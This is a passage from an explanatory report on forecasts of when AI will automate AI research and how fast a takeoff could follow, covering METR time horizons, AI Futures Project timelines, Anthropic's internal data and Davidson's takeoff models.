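| 7 months | March 2029 | Early 2031 |

Chan and colleagues tentatively estimate that AI will be able to automate projects of several months by mid-2028. At their doubling time, the horizon would by then exceed three years of full-time work, so their estimate allows for the trend to slow considerably.

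All of these dates rely on extrapolation to tasks longer than about 16 hours, because METR described Mythos Preview as being at the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks. METR's existing tasks also have clear goals, whereas a research project that lasts months usually has a vague goal that changes along the way and depends on what other teams are doing. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a November 2026 test of six models on real tasks from its staff's work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, although two were at the top of its capabilities index.

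Nobody knows what time horizon would count as automation either. The AI Futures Project doubts that any finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. Until April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo required a horizon of three years at 80 per cent reliability. He then lowered this to one year because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The change brings his threshold 1.6 doublings closer, or about six months at the recent pace.

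Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland also differ over how to count work that many people do in parallel. If ten people finish a project in a month, its length could be counted as one month or ten, a difference of more than three doublings. Kokotajlo argues that an AI might not need a very long horizon, because it could improve fast enough to stay ahead of the tasks it faces. Lifland says he doesn't fully understand this argument.

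### The Automated Coder and its moving date

The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model starts from METR's trend but allows for it to slow if growth in chips and staff slows, or to speed up if AI assistance accelerates research. The model also allows doublings to get easier at longer horizons, because an AI that beat people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon.

With Lifland's settings, the model's median date for an Automated Coder was late 2030. He moved his own median to mid-2032 to allow for mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. He gave a 10 per cent chance of arrival before mid-2027 and a 10 per cent chance after 2085. The project's previous model had produced dates three to five years earlier. Most of the change came from modelling AI's effect on research differently, not from new evidence, which shows how much these dates depend on the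 forecaster's assumptions.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the April revision mainly to faster progress in coding. METR had issued a new version of its test, and recent models had stayed on the steeper trend. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore cut their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months respectively. They also pointed to Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, which was earning revenue at an annual rate of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release.

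In August the project added a method that doesn't use the time horizon. It starts with coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers, and assumes that the gain above 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2 and the doubling time of the gain at five months, and thought that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes

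$$\log_2 19 \approx 4.2$$

doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028.

The threshold matters much less here than it does for time horizons. Raising it from 20 to 32, the median in the full model, adds less than four months. The starting point matters more. If the true uplift in August was 1.2, the date moves back by a year.

The five-month doubling time is also uncertain. Surveys of Anthropic's staff put uplift at 1.25 in September 2025 and at 4 about seven months later, so the gain above 1 doubled roughly every two months. Kokotajlo chose a slower rate, partly because Mythos Preview was ahead of the company's long-term trend and partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower. The surveys aren't strictly comparable, because the first figure is a median among some of the heaviest users of Claude Code and the second is an average from a later poll.

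A third method extrapolated AI companies' revenue, and all three gave similar dates. The forecasters found the agreement somewhat encouraging, but they chose the inputs for all three methods and acknowledge that they may have subconsciously leaned towards results they already expected.

### The November revision

In November Lifland and colleagues switched to forecasting the Superhuman AI Researcher. They all thought it would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. In August Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only an even chance of arriving before 2029. Since this milestone is harder than the Automated Coder, the forecasts moved by more than the table shows.

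The main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a small METR team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data. The team estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Eighty per cent of the rise from 1 to 1.9 is 0.72, so AI by itself would make progress about 1.7 times as fast.

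This is the best outside evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, but the estimate isn't robust. The estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. Including models from other developers lowers the estimate to 1.4, and AI's own contribution would then be about 1.3. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR arrived at 80 per cent.

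Lifland and colleagues used several methods to turn the new evidence into a date for a Superhuman AI Researcher.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in the research speed-up from each point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 |
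| Productivity gains reported by staff | Mid-2028 |

The earliest date is the least convincing because it comes only from simulations in which AI was speeding up progress this much by November. With Kokotajlo's August settings, fewer than 4 per cent of simulations met that condition, and they were the ones that were already fastest. When Lifland and colleagues also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the date moved later. They suggested possible reasons why their model had missed the acceleration but reached no strong conclusion. Most of the other methods rely on figures from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than five independent forecasts would be.

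### What Anthropic reports about its own work

Anthropic says AI completed 1 per cent of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26 per cent in August. A straight line through those two figures reaches 100 per cent in November 2027. If the share instead follows an S-shaped curve, in which the odds that AI does a given piece of work grow by a constant factor each month, it reaches 99 per cent in April 2027.

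Both calculations assume that the remaining work will be as easy to automate as the work AI has already taken over. Companies presumably hand over the easiest work first, so progress could slow sharply near the end. Anthropic also did the rating itself, and it published only totals, so outsiders can't see which kinds of work remain.

The share of code that AI writes is easier to measure but less informative about research. The AI safety group Redwood Research guessed that even if AI wrote 90 per cent of a company's code, its engineers might be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value. Anthropic's typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

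Thomas Kwa of METR has considered what such a large rise implies, though some of his colleagues disagree with his analysis. If an engineer used to spend half the day on work other than coding, and each piece of code still needs as much of that other work, infinitely fast coding could only double the output. An eightfold rise therefore means that the other work also sped up, or that engineers now produce code that once wouldn't have been worth the effort. The second clearly explains part of the rise. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes to reduce one class of errors, a job the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years.

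Reported productivity is closer to what forecasters need. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. METR (2026) criticised the company's use of an earlier survey, citing the small sample, the framing of the questions and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. METR's own study found that AI made software developers only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. That is probably too low, since developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

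Even an accurate productivity figure wouldn't be enough to work out how much faster AI progresses, because researchers still have to wait for experiments. Redwood Research guesses in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that staff would have to work about five times as fast to double the pace of progress. The AI Futures Model implies about eight times. Anthropic has said that doubling the pace would take roughly ten times the fourfold uplift it observed, or about 40 times. A fourfold gain would therefore nearly double the pace of progress on Redwood's conversion but make little difference on Anthropic's. METR's finding of a 1.7-fold speed-up fits Redwood's conversion better, unless productivity had risen enormously by October.

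### Giving AI a research problem

A more direct approach is to give AI a research problem and see what it produces. Models do extremely well when people supply the goal and a way to score the result. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up the code that trains a small AI. Claude Opus 4 achieved roughly a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The size of these gains depends on how inefficient the starting code was, but the models did get better at the task.

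Anthropic also gave a team of Claude agents the task of studying how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23 per cent of the gap between the weaker model's results and the best the stronger one could do. The agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the method did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

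People also supplied the problem, and usually a score, in TasteVal, where the best model came out ahead of human experts.

Models can judge other people's research ideas to some extent, though choosing between two ideas is easier than coming up with a better one. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* cites a 2025 study by Wen and colleagues in which AI systems predicted which of two ideas would do better on benchmarks, and in some cases outperformed human experts.

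Chan and colleagues describe an automated pipeline that generated research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. Workshops can have lower standards than the main conference, and passing review doesn't show that a paper moves the field forward. An AI with these strengths might come close to replacing programmers but still be far from replacing the best researchers.

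The results of another Anthropic test depended heavily on which human decisions the models were compared with. The company collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had made an unhelpful choice, and asked models what they would have done next. A separate Claude, which could see how each session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64 per cent of the time, up from 51 per cent for Opus 4.5. But in 127 cases where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. The models seem to be getting better at avoiding researchers' mistakes, but they rarely improve on good decisions.

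### Asking experts

The 2023 survey of AI academics gave much later dates, but the answers depended heavily on the wording. The medians for its two definitions of general AI were 69 years apart. Answers also changed greatly depending on whether the survey gave a year and asked for the probability of reaching a milestone by then, or gave a probability and asked for the year. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* adds that most experts don't seem to have thought much about when general AI will arrive. Forecasts combined from the prediction sites Metaculus and Manifold were much earlier, with a 50% chance by 2030.

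General AI is also a broader milestone than the automation of AI research. If it has to match professionals in every occupation, a single difficult one is enough to delay it. If AI had an independent 95 per cent chance of matching professionals in each of 100 occupations by some date, it would have only a 0.6 per cent chance of matching them in all 100. Occupations aren't really independent, since one advance can help with many of them, but matching professionals in all of them is still a very demanding condition. AI research could be among the first occupations to be automated, because the work is mostly digital and AI companies have a strong incentive to automate it.

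The survey is also old. Chan and colleagues note that the best AI systems in 2023 could complete only tasks that take people seconds, but today's best systems complete AI research tasks that take experts hours or days. It would be useful to ask the same academics now when AI will replace the best AI researchers, since their answer could be decades earlier.

Company leaders expect AI research to be automated soon. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expects an automated AI researcher by 2028. Leaders see internal evidence that others can't, but they have an interest in persuading investors and recruits that progress is fast.

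### Measurements that would narrow the gap

The early forecasts mostly extend trends in well-specified work and assume that judgement will keep up. Anthropic defends a version of this view by arguing that new paradigms arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling up and fixing what breaks. If so, AI could greatly accelerate research without much originality. Sceptics can reply that Anthropic still sees a large gap between Claude and people in choosing goals, and that a small amount of human work could slow everything else. Anthropic already has a mild form of this problem, because its staff can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

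*Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes 14 measurements, several of which are directly relevant to this dispute. The most informative would probably be trials that give the same research tasks to people alone, AI alone and people working with AI. If AI alone did as well as the mixed teams, people would be adding nothing, which is a stronger result than either of the AI Futures Project's definitions requires. Such trials are expensive, and they would need to test choosing problems as well as solving them to avoid the weakness of existing benchmarks.

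Companies could collect other evidence more easily. They already know how much they spend on staff and computing, and a rising share for computing could mean that AI is taking over work or just that training runs have become larger. It would help to separate the compute that runs AI for a company's own staff from the compute that serves customers, although companies regard that information as highly sensitive. Headcount is a poor guide because people may become more valuable until the last essential tasks are automated, so a company might keep hiring until then.

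Records of what AI may do without human approval would show whether a company trusts it with important decisions, such as starting a large training run. A written rule requiring human approval can be misleading if staff approve every request without reading the requests. Companies could therefore also ask the people responsible for major decisions how much AI contributed to each one.

Most of these measures would miss a sudden change near the end. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* warns that AI could do nearly all the work while one human task, such as setting the direction of research, held back progress. Automating that task might greatly accelerate research but barely change the share of work AI does. Software that tracks how researchers spend their time could give some warning. If most of their hours went into one remaining activity, forecasters would know which ability to test next. However,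 the software would miss any thinking researchers do away from their screens.

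## What the returns imply for the speed of takeoff

Once AI does all of a lab's research, the speed of takeoff depends on how many doublings of algorithmic efficiency the AI needs to cross the human range, and on whether each doubling takes less time than the last.

### Four cases

Suppose a lab with a fixed stock of chips has just automated its research, and the next doubling of efficiency takes three months. Its AI needs four doublings to go from a competent researcher to the best in the world if returns are steep, and 20 if they are gentle. Twenty is roughly the number of doublings between an average chess player and Kasparov. Suppose also that each doubling takes 20 per cent less time than the last when $r$ is above 1, and 25 per cent more when it is below 1. The table shows how long the AI takes to cross the range.

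| Ability rises | $r$ above 1 | $r$ below 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Steeply (4 doublings) | 9 months | 17 months |
| Gently (20 doublings) | 15 months | 86 years |

If returns are steep and $r$ is above 1, the AI passes the best human researcher after nine months and the next four doublings take less than four months, which is the intelligence explosion Good described.

With gentle returns and an $r$ above 1, progress looks unremarkable at first. The AI takes more than 13 months to complete the first ten doublings, then about six weeks to complete the other ten. A forecaster who extrapolated from the first year would greatly overestimate how long the crossing takes.

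With steep returns and an $r$ below 1, the crossing takes only about twice as long as it would with an $r$ above 1. But the next four doublings take three and a half years, and the four after that take more than eight years. The AI could therefore overtake every human researcher quickly without an intelligence explosion. If the first doubling took one month, it would overtake them in less than six months.

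If returns are gentle and $r$ is below 1, better software alone would take most of a century to get the AI there. New chips would almost certainly get it there sooner.

An $r$ above 1 doesn't guarantee a fast start either. If the first doubling took two years, the crossing would take about six years with steep returns and ten with gentle ones. The acceleration could also be too weak to matter much. If each doubling took only 1 per cent less time than the last, 20 doublings would take 55 months, compared with 60 at a constant pace.

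The two kinds of returns are not quite independent, although the table treats them that way. It assumes that each doubling of efficiency adds as much research as doubling the number of AI researchers. If steep returns made each doubling of efficiency equivalent to two doublings of the number of researchers, progress would accelerate whenever $r$ was above 0.5. So steep returns could also cause an explosion in a lab whose $r$ is somewhat below 1, provided the added ability is useful for research.

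### Davidson's compute gap

*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (Davidson, 2023) presented an influential early model of takeoff that focused mainly on how much AI has to improve. It compared an AI that could readily do 20 per cent of the economy's cognitive tasks, weighted by their value in 2022, with one that could do all of them. Davidson's best guess was that training the second would take 10,000 times as much effective compute, or about 13 doublings.

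The length of takeoff is then the size of the gap divided by how fast effective compute grows. At the recent rate of 12- to 15-fold a year, crossing a 10,000-fold gap would take about three and a half years. Davidson expected growth of more than fivefold a year in this period and thought it could reach 100-fold, as investors spent more and AI took over some of the research. At 100-fold a year, it would take two years to cross the gap.

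He had little direct evidence for the size of the gap. One argument for a small gap is that chimpanzees probably couldn't do 20 per cent of human tasks, even if evolution had shaped them for it, and a human brain has about three times as many synapses as a chimpanzee's. A language model three times as large needs roughly three times as much training text, so the difference in synapses corresponds to about ten times the training compute.

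He also argued that partly automating a job is hard because its tasks depend on one another. Companies usually reorganise the work over decades to fit a new technology. If AI improves too fast for them to do this, an AI that can do a fifth of a job may not be much easier to build than one that can do all of it.

The main argument for a large gap is that AI has different strengths from people. Its speed and memory might let it do a fifth of the economy's tasks while it is still far from being able to do the rest. Machines have already taken over perhaps 80 per cent of the cognitive tasks that people did in 1700, using methods that came nowhere near automating all of them. Davidson noted that language models seemed likely to solve some benchmarks with 10,000 times less training compute than others, and he expected real tasks to vary more than benchmarks do. The comparison with chimpanzees treats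 intelligence as a single scale, so it doesn't account for this variation.

Events since 2023 partly support the case for a large gap. AI has proved a famous conjecture but doesn't yet meet the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

If the gap in effective compute is small, takeoff can be very fast without any sudden jump. Suppose AI needs only ten times more effective compute to go from performing a fifth of all tasks to performing all of them. At the recent growth rate of about 25 per cent a month, that would take ten or eleven months, and AI would pass through every percentage in between. Even assuming no discontinuity, Davidson put the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year at about 15 per cent.

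His overall probabilities were conditional on AI being able to do all cognitive tasks by 2100. They also depended on where he started counting and on how much compute full automation would need.

| Takeoff shorter than | From 20% of economic tasks | From 20% of AI research tasks | From 20% of economic tasks, if full automation needs far less compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 25% | 10% | 40% |
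| 3 years | 50% | 30% | 70% |
| 10 years | 80% | 70% | 90% |

Takeoff looks slower when measured from AI research tasks because Davidson expected AI to automate those first, so the measurement starts earlier. In the last column, the training requirement is 100,000 times lower. With his chosen settings, the model predicted general AI in 2040. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* notes that compute and algorithms have both improved faster than he assumed, and that updating those assumptions moves the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

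All these figures concern what AI could do. Davidson expected companies to take much longer to adopt it, perhaps ten years to go from using it for 20 per cent of tasks to using it for more than 95 per cent, because of regulation, caution and opposition from workers.

### Simulating an explosion

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, starts at the point where AI has automated all AI research. It assumes that a lab can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs that each think 30 times as fast. This multiplies research labour by 900, while the lab's compute stays the same.

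In Davidson and Houlden's model, having 30 times as many researchers, each thinking 30 times as fast, would make software progress about 15 times as fast. The extra researchers multiply the pace by $30^{0.3}$, or 2.8, and the faster thinking multiplies it by $30^{0.5}$, or 5.5. The combined speedup is less than 30 × 30, or 900, because researchers duplicate work and have to wait for experiments.

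Five AI researchers gave a similar range in a survey. Their answers implied a tenfold speed-up when they estimated the total directly, and a 28-fold speed-up when they estimated each source of improvement separately. Davidson and Houlden chose a range of 2 to 32, with a median of 8. They chose a cautious figure because earlier AI systems would already have found many of the easy improvements.

The second step is to decide whether progress then speeds up or slows down. They use their own estimate of $r$, 0.4 to 3.6 with a median of 1.2. Each doubling of software takes

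$$2^{\,p\left(\frac{1}{r}-1\right)}$$

times as long as the one before, where $p$ is the number of times the pace doubles when the lab doubles the number of researchers working in parallel. The median $p$ is 0.3. At the median $r$, each doubling takes only about 3 per cent less time than the last. At 3.6 it takes 14 per cent less, and at 0.4 it takes 37 per cent more.

The third step is to estimate how far software can improve. Davidson and Houlden guess that training the first AI to automate research would take about $10^{28}$ operations. A person's brain performs an estimated $10^{24}$ operations while they grow up and learn a profession, so training might become about 10,000 times as efficient before it matches human learning.

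They think AI could then go well beyond human learning. A brain has about $10^{14}$ synapses but takes in only about $10^9$ pieces of data in 30 years. If the brain followed the same rules as language models, it would learn far more efficiently with more data. AI could also study better material and use learning rules that are physically impossible in a brain. They add up these guesses, reduce the total to avoid double counting, and put the limit 6 to 16 orders of magnitude away.

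In the simulation, $r$ falls by an equal amount with each doubling of software and reaches zero at the limit. If $r$ starts at 1.2, it drops to 1 after a sixth of the doublings needed to reach the limit, and progress slows from then on.

The simulation also needs a starting pace. Davidson and Houlden estimate that software has recently doubled every three months, where a doubling is an improvement as useful as having twice as many copies of the AI. With a speed-up of 8, the first doubling takes about 11 days. The simulation then calculates successive doublings until software reaches its limit. It runs many times with different values drawn from the ranges, and counts the runs in which a given amount of progress happens within a given period.

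They assume that software has recently produced half of all AI progress and hardware the other half. Making three years of overall progress in one year therefore requires six years' worth of software progress. The last column of the table shows the probabilities if software progress stayed at its initial speed.

| Overall AI progress | Period | Simulation | Initial speed-up only |
|---|---|---|---|
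| 3 years or more | 1 year | 57% | 60% |
| 10 years or more | 1 year | 18% | 17% |
| 3 years or more | 4 months | 41% | 21% |
| 10 years or more | 4 months | 12% | 0% |

Three years of progress is roughly the gap between GPT-2 and ChatGPT, or between ChatGPT and OpenAI's o3 reasoning model. It is about a thousandfold increase in effective compute.

### How much the guesses matter

Davidson and Houlden put little faith in the exact numbers and warn that "garbage in, garbage out" applies. As the table shows, the simulation gives almost the same probabilities over a full year as a calculation with no feedback, because runs that accelerate roughly cancel out runs that slow down or reach the limit. The one-year results therefore depend mostly on the guess that automation makes software progress 2 to 32 times as fast. If that range were 1 to 16, the calculation without feedback would give a 35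 per cent chance of three years' progress in one year and no chance of ten years' progress.

Feedback matters much more for the four-month results, where it doubles the chance of three years' progress. So the estimate of $r$ affects the risk of a very sudden burst more than the amount of progress to expect over a year.

Davidson and Houlden mainly defend a rougher conclusion. They say that AI progress over a year could easily be more than three times as fast as now and might be more than ten times as fast, but wouldn't be 30 times as fast without a major new paradigm. They also tried a version in which AI takes over research gradually. The chance of three years' progress in one year barely changed, at 59 per cent, but the chance of ten years' progress rose to 32 per cent. Part of that rise comes from starting with less advanced software, which means a higher $r$ and a more distant limit.

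### How many AI researchers the chips could run

One check on the initial speed-up is to count how many AI researchers a lab could actually run. Chan and colleagues start from an estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about $10^{13}$ tokens, or small pieces of text, each day. On a benchmark of AI research, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, the length of a human working day. Dividing one by the other gives

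$$\frac{10^{13}}{5\times10^{5}} = 2\times10^{7},$$

or 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for an error of about a factor of ten in either direction, so their range is 2 million to 200 million.

If such a company had 2,000 human researchers, AI would multiply its research labour by 1,000 to 100,000. With Davidson and Houlden's median $p$ of 0.3, software progress would be 8 to 32 times as fast, which is the upper half of their range.

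The count is generous in some ways. It includes all the chips that now run models, leaving none to serve customers. A model can also write 500,000 tokens without doing a useful day's work, so an AI that could replace a researcher might need to think for much longer.

### Whether the gains would soon run out

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubted in 2025 that a software intelligence explosion could last for more than about one order of magnitude (3.3 doublings) of algorithmic progress. Davidson and Houlden count a tenfold increase in effective compute as one year of recent AI progress, so if Erdil and Barnett are right, better software could add at most about a year of progress at the recent rate.

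The main reply is that the brain seems to learn thousands of times more efficiently than AI, so there must be much better algorithms to find. Gundlach also estimates a 155-fold improvement at constant training compute, which is a precedent for larger gains.

These replies show that software can improve by more than a factor of ten, but not that a lab with fixed chips could find the improvements quickly. The 155-fold gain took 11 years and came mostly from the transformer. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that returns might fall sharply long before software reaches its limit, perhaps because finding better algorithms would require enormous experiments.

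Even a tenfold improvement could matter a great deal if ability rises steeply. In the example with steep returns, it takes the AI most of the way from a competent researcher to the best in the world. Erdil and Barnett's objection is therefore much stronger against an explosion than against a fast crossing of the human range.

### Forecasts of the length of takeoff

The AI Futures Project measures takeoff from full automation of coding to superintelligence. In its December 2025 model, a superintelligence is an AI whose lead over the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional.

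The group's early forecasts relied heavily on intuition. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* set out milestones from a superhuman coder onwards and argued that there was too little evidence to predict takeoff without intuitive judgement. In the *AI 2027* scenario, takeoff began and ended in 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 had been about 65 per cent as fast as the scenario predicted. At that pace, takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

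In December 2025, Lifland gave a 30 per cent chance that superintelligence would follow automated coding within a year, and a 60 per cent chance within three. The model's estimates were 26 and 43 per cent, lower partly because it leaves out AI's effect on chip production and the wider economy. In some simulations takeoff took months once AI could replace the best researchers, and in others it stalled until the lab got more compute.

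*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* changed the model so that software improvements take effect only after a lab has trained a new AI with them. This lowered the estimated chance of a very fast takeoff. After METR's assessment of Anthropic in November, Lifland and colleagues expected AI to replace the best researchers in 2027 and gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that it would beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

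Together, these forecasts imply a short gap between AI replacing the best researchers and AI beating top experts in nearly every other field. If someone gives the first a 75 per cent chance of happening by the end of 2027 and the second a 50 per cent chance, then in two thirds of the cases where the first happens by then, the second would too. Beating top experts is still well short of the group's definition of superintelligence.

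Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment, reached a similar conclusion in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. A simple model by Davidson, which Lifland and colleagues discuss, also gives about a year, but only if better software alone can sustain the acceleration. Both forecasts therefore assume the kind of feedback that researchers disagree about.

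Earlier forecasters thought even a moderate acceleration was unlikely. Cunningham and colleagues cite an August 2025 pilot study by METR in which the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record in forecasting competitions) gave it 8 per cent. They made these forecasts before most of the recent evidence of acceleration appeared.

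### What the recent acceleration says about feedback

AI could automate research soon without causing an explosion. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) writes that METR's report strongly persuaded him that automation is closer, but only moderately increased his confidence that progress would then keep accelerating with fixed compute.

He divides the feedback loop into three links. The link from more capable models to more research labour now looks much stronger to him, because a moderate rise on the Epoch index came with a large rise in useful work. The link from research effort to better models looks slightly stronger, since the recent speed-up was partly due to progress becoming easier. He changed his mind least about the third link, whether more labour can make up for a shortage of compute.

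Davidson argues that labour has already made progress about twice as fast, and that this rules out the strictest views of how much compute limits research. It does rule out some of them. For example, if compute has a weight of two thirds and its elasticity of substitution with labour is 0.5, no amount of labour can make progress more than 1.5 times as fast.

With equal weights, however, progress can at most double in speed. The fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported would then make progress 1.6 times as fast, close to the 1.7 implied by METR's figures. If that is what happened, Anthropic is already near the limit, and millions of AI researchers would add little. If the true productivity gain was smaller, METR's figures would be harder to reconcile with such a low limit. Davidson thinks the most plausible view has always been that compute becomes a serious constraint later.

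### Growth spurts

Progress can also accelerate for a while and then stall, even if AI is improving itself. Cunningham and colleagues think such growth spurts are likely because AI is better at improving some parts of model training than others.

Suppose training has two necessary parts and AI can improve only one of them. If their compute costs add up, overall efficiency $A$ is given by

$$\frac{1}{A} = \frac{1}{A_1} + \frac{1}{A_2},$$

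where $A_1$ is the efficiency of the part AI can't improve and $A_2$ is the efficiency of the part it can. If both parts cost the same at first, doubling $A_2$ makes training a third more efficient overall. Raising $A_2$ tenfold gives an 82 per cent gain, and even an infinite improvement would only double overall efficiency. The feedback loop weakens as the improved part comes to account for less and less of the cost.

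A spurt also ends if the part AI is improving gets close to a natural limit. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, for example, better code can at most double its speed. Some algorithms, by contrast, have improved by many orders of magnitude and may still improve much more.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with tasks whose results are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with designing new architectures. The 52-fold speed-up that Mythos Preview achieved on Anthropic's small training program is the kind of gain that could produce a spurt of progress. But if that program accounted for half the cost of developing a model, making it 52 times faster would not quite double overall efficiency.

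Doublings get shorter both during a spurt and at the start of an explosion, so the trend alone can't distinguish the two. It would be more informative to know whether AI had also begun to speed up the parts of training it previously couldn't improve.

### Acceleration confined to AI research

AI might also get rapidly better at improving algorithms without getting much better at most other work. Let $E$ be the percentage by which the speed of algorithmic progress rises when efficiency rises by 1 per cent, counting all the feedback. Efficiency accelerates on its own if $E$ is above 1. But Cunningham and colleagues show that broad ability, the kind that matters to the wider economy, accelerates only if

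$$E + \frac{d\log \varepsilon_{B,A}}{d\log A} > 1,$$

where $\varepsilon_{B,A}$ is the elasticity of broad ability with respect to algorithmic efficiency. The second term is negative if each further gain in efficiency does less for broad ability than the last.

Suppose $E$ is 1.2, so efficiency is accelerating, but $\varepsilon_{B,A}$ falls by 0.3 per cent for every 1 per cent gain in efficiency. The sum is $1.2 - 0.3 = 0.9$, so the growth of broad ability slows even while AI research speeds up. This could happen if training on problems with checkable answers were enough for AI to surpass people at improving algorithms, but other work required data that labs couldn't easily collect.

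In that case, AI might solve long-standing problems in mathematics and computational chemistry while improving slowly at less self-contained work. A forecaster who looked only at research benchmarks would expect a much faster takeoff than occurred in the rest of the economy.

The imbalance might not last. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an AI built to raise benchmark scores could discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples and keeps learning while in use. Scarce data is one of the main reasons broad ability might lag behind, so such an algorithm could quickly extend the acceleration to other kinds of work.
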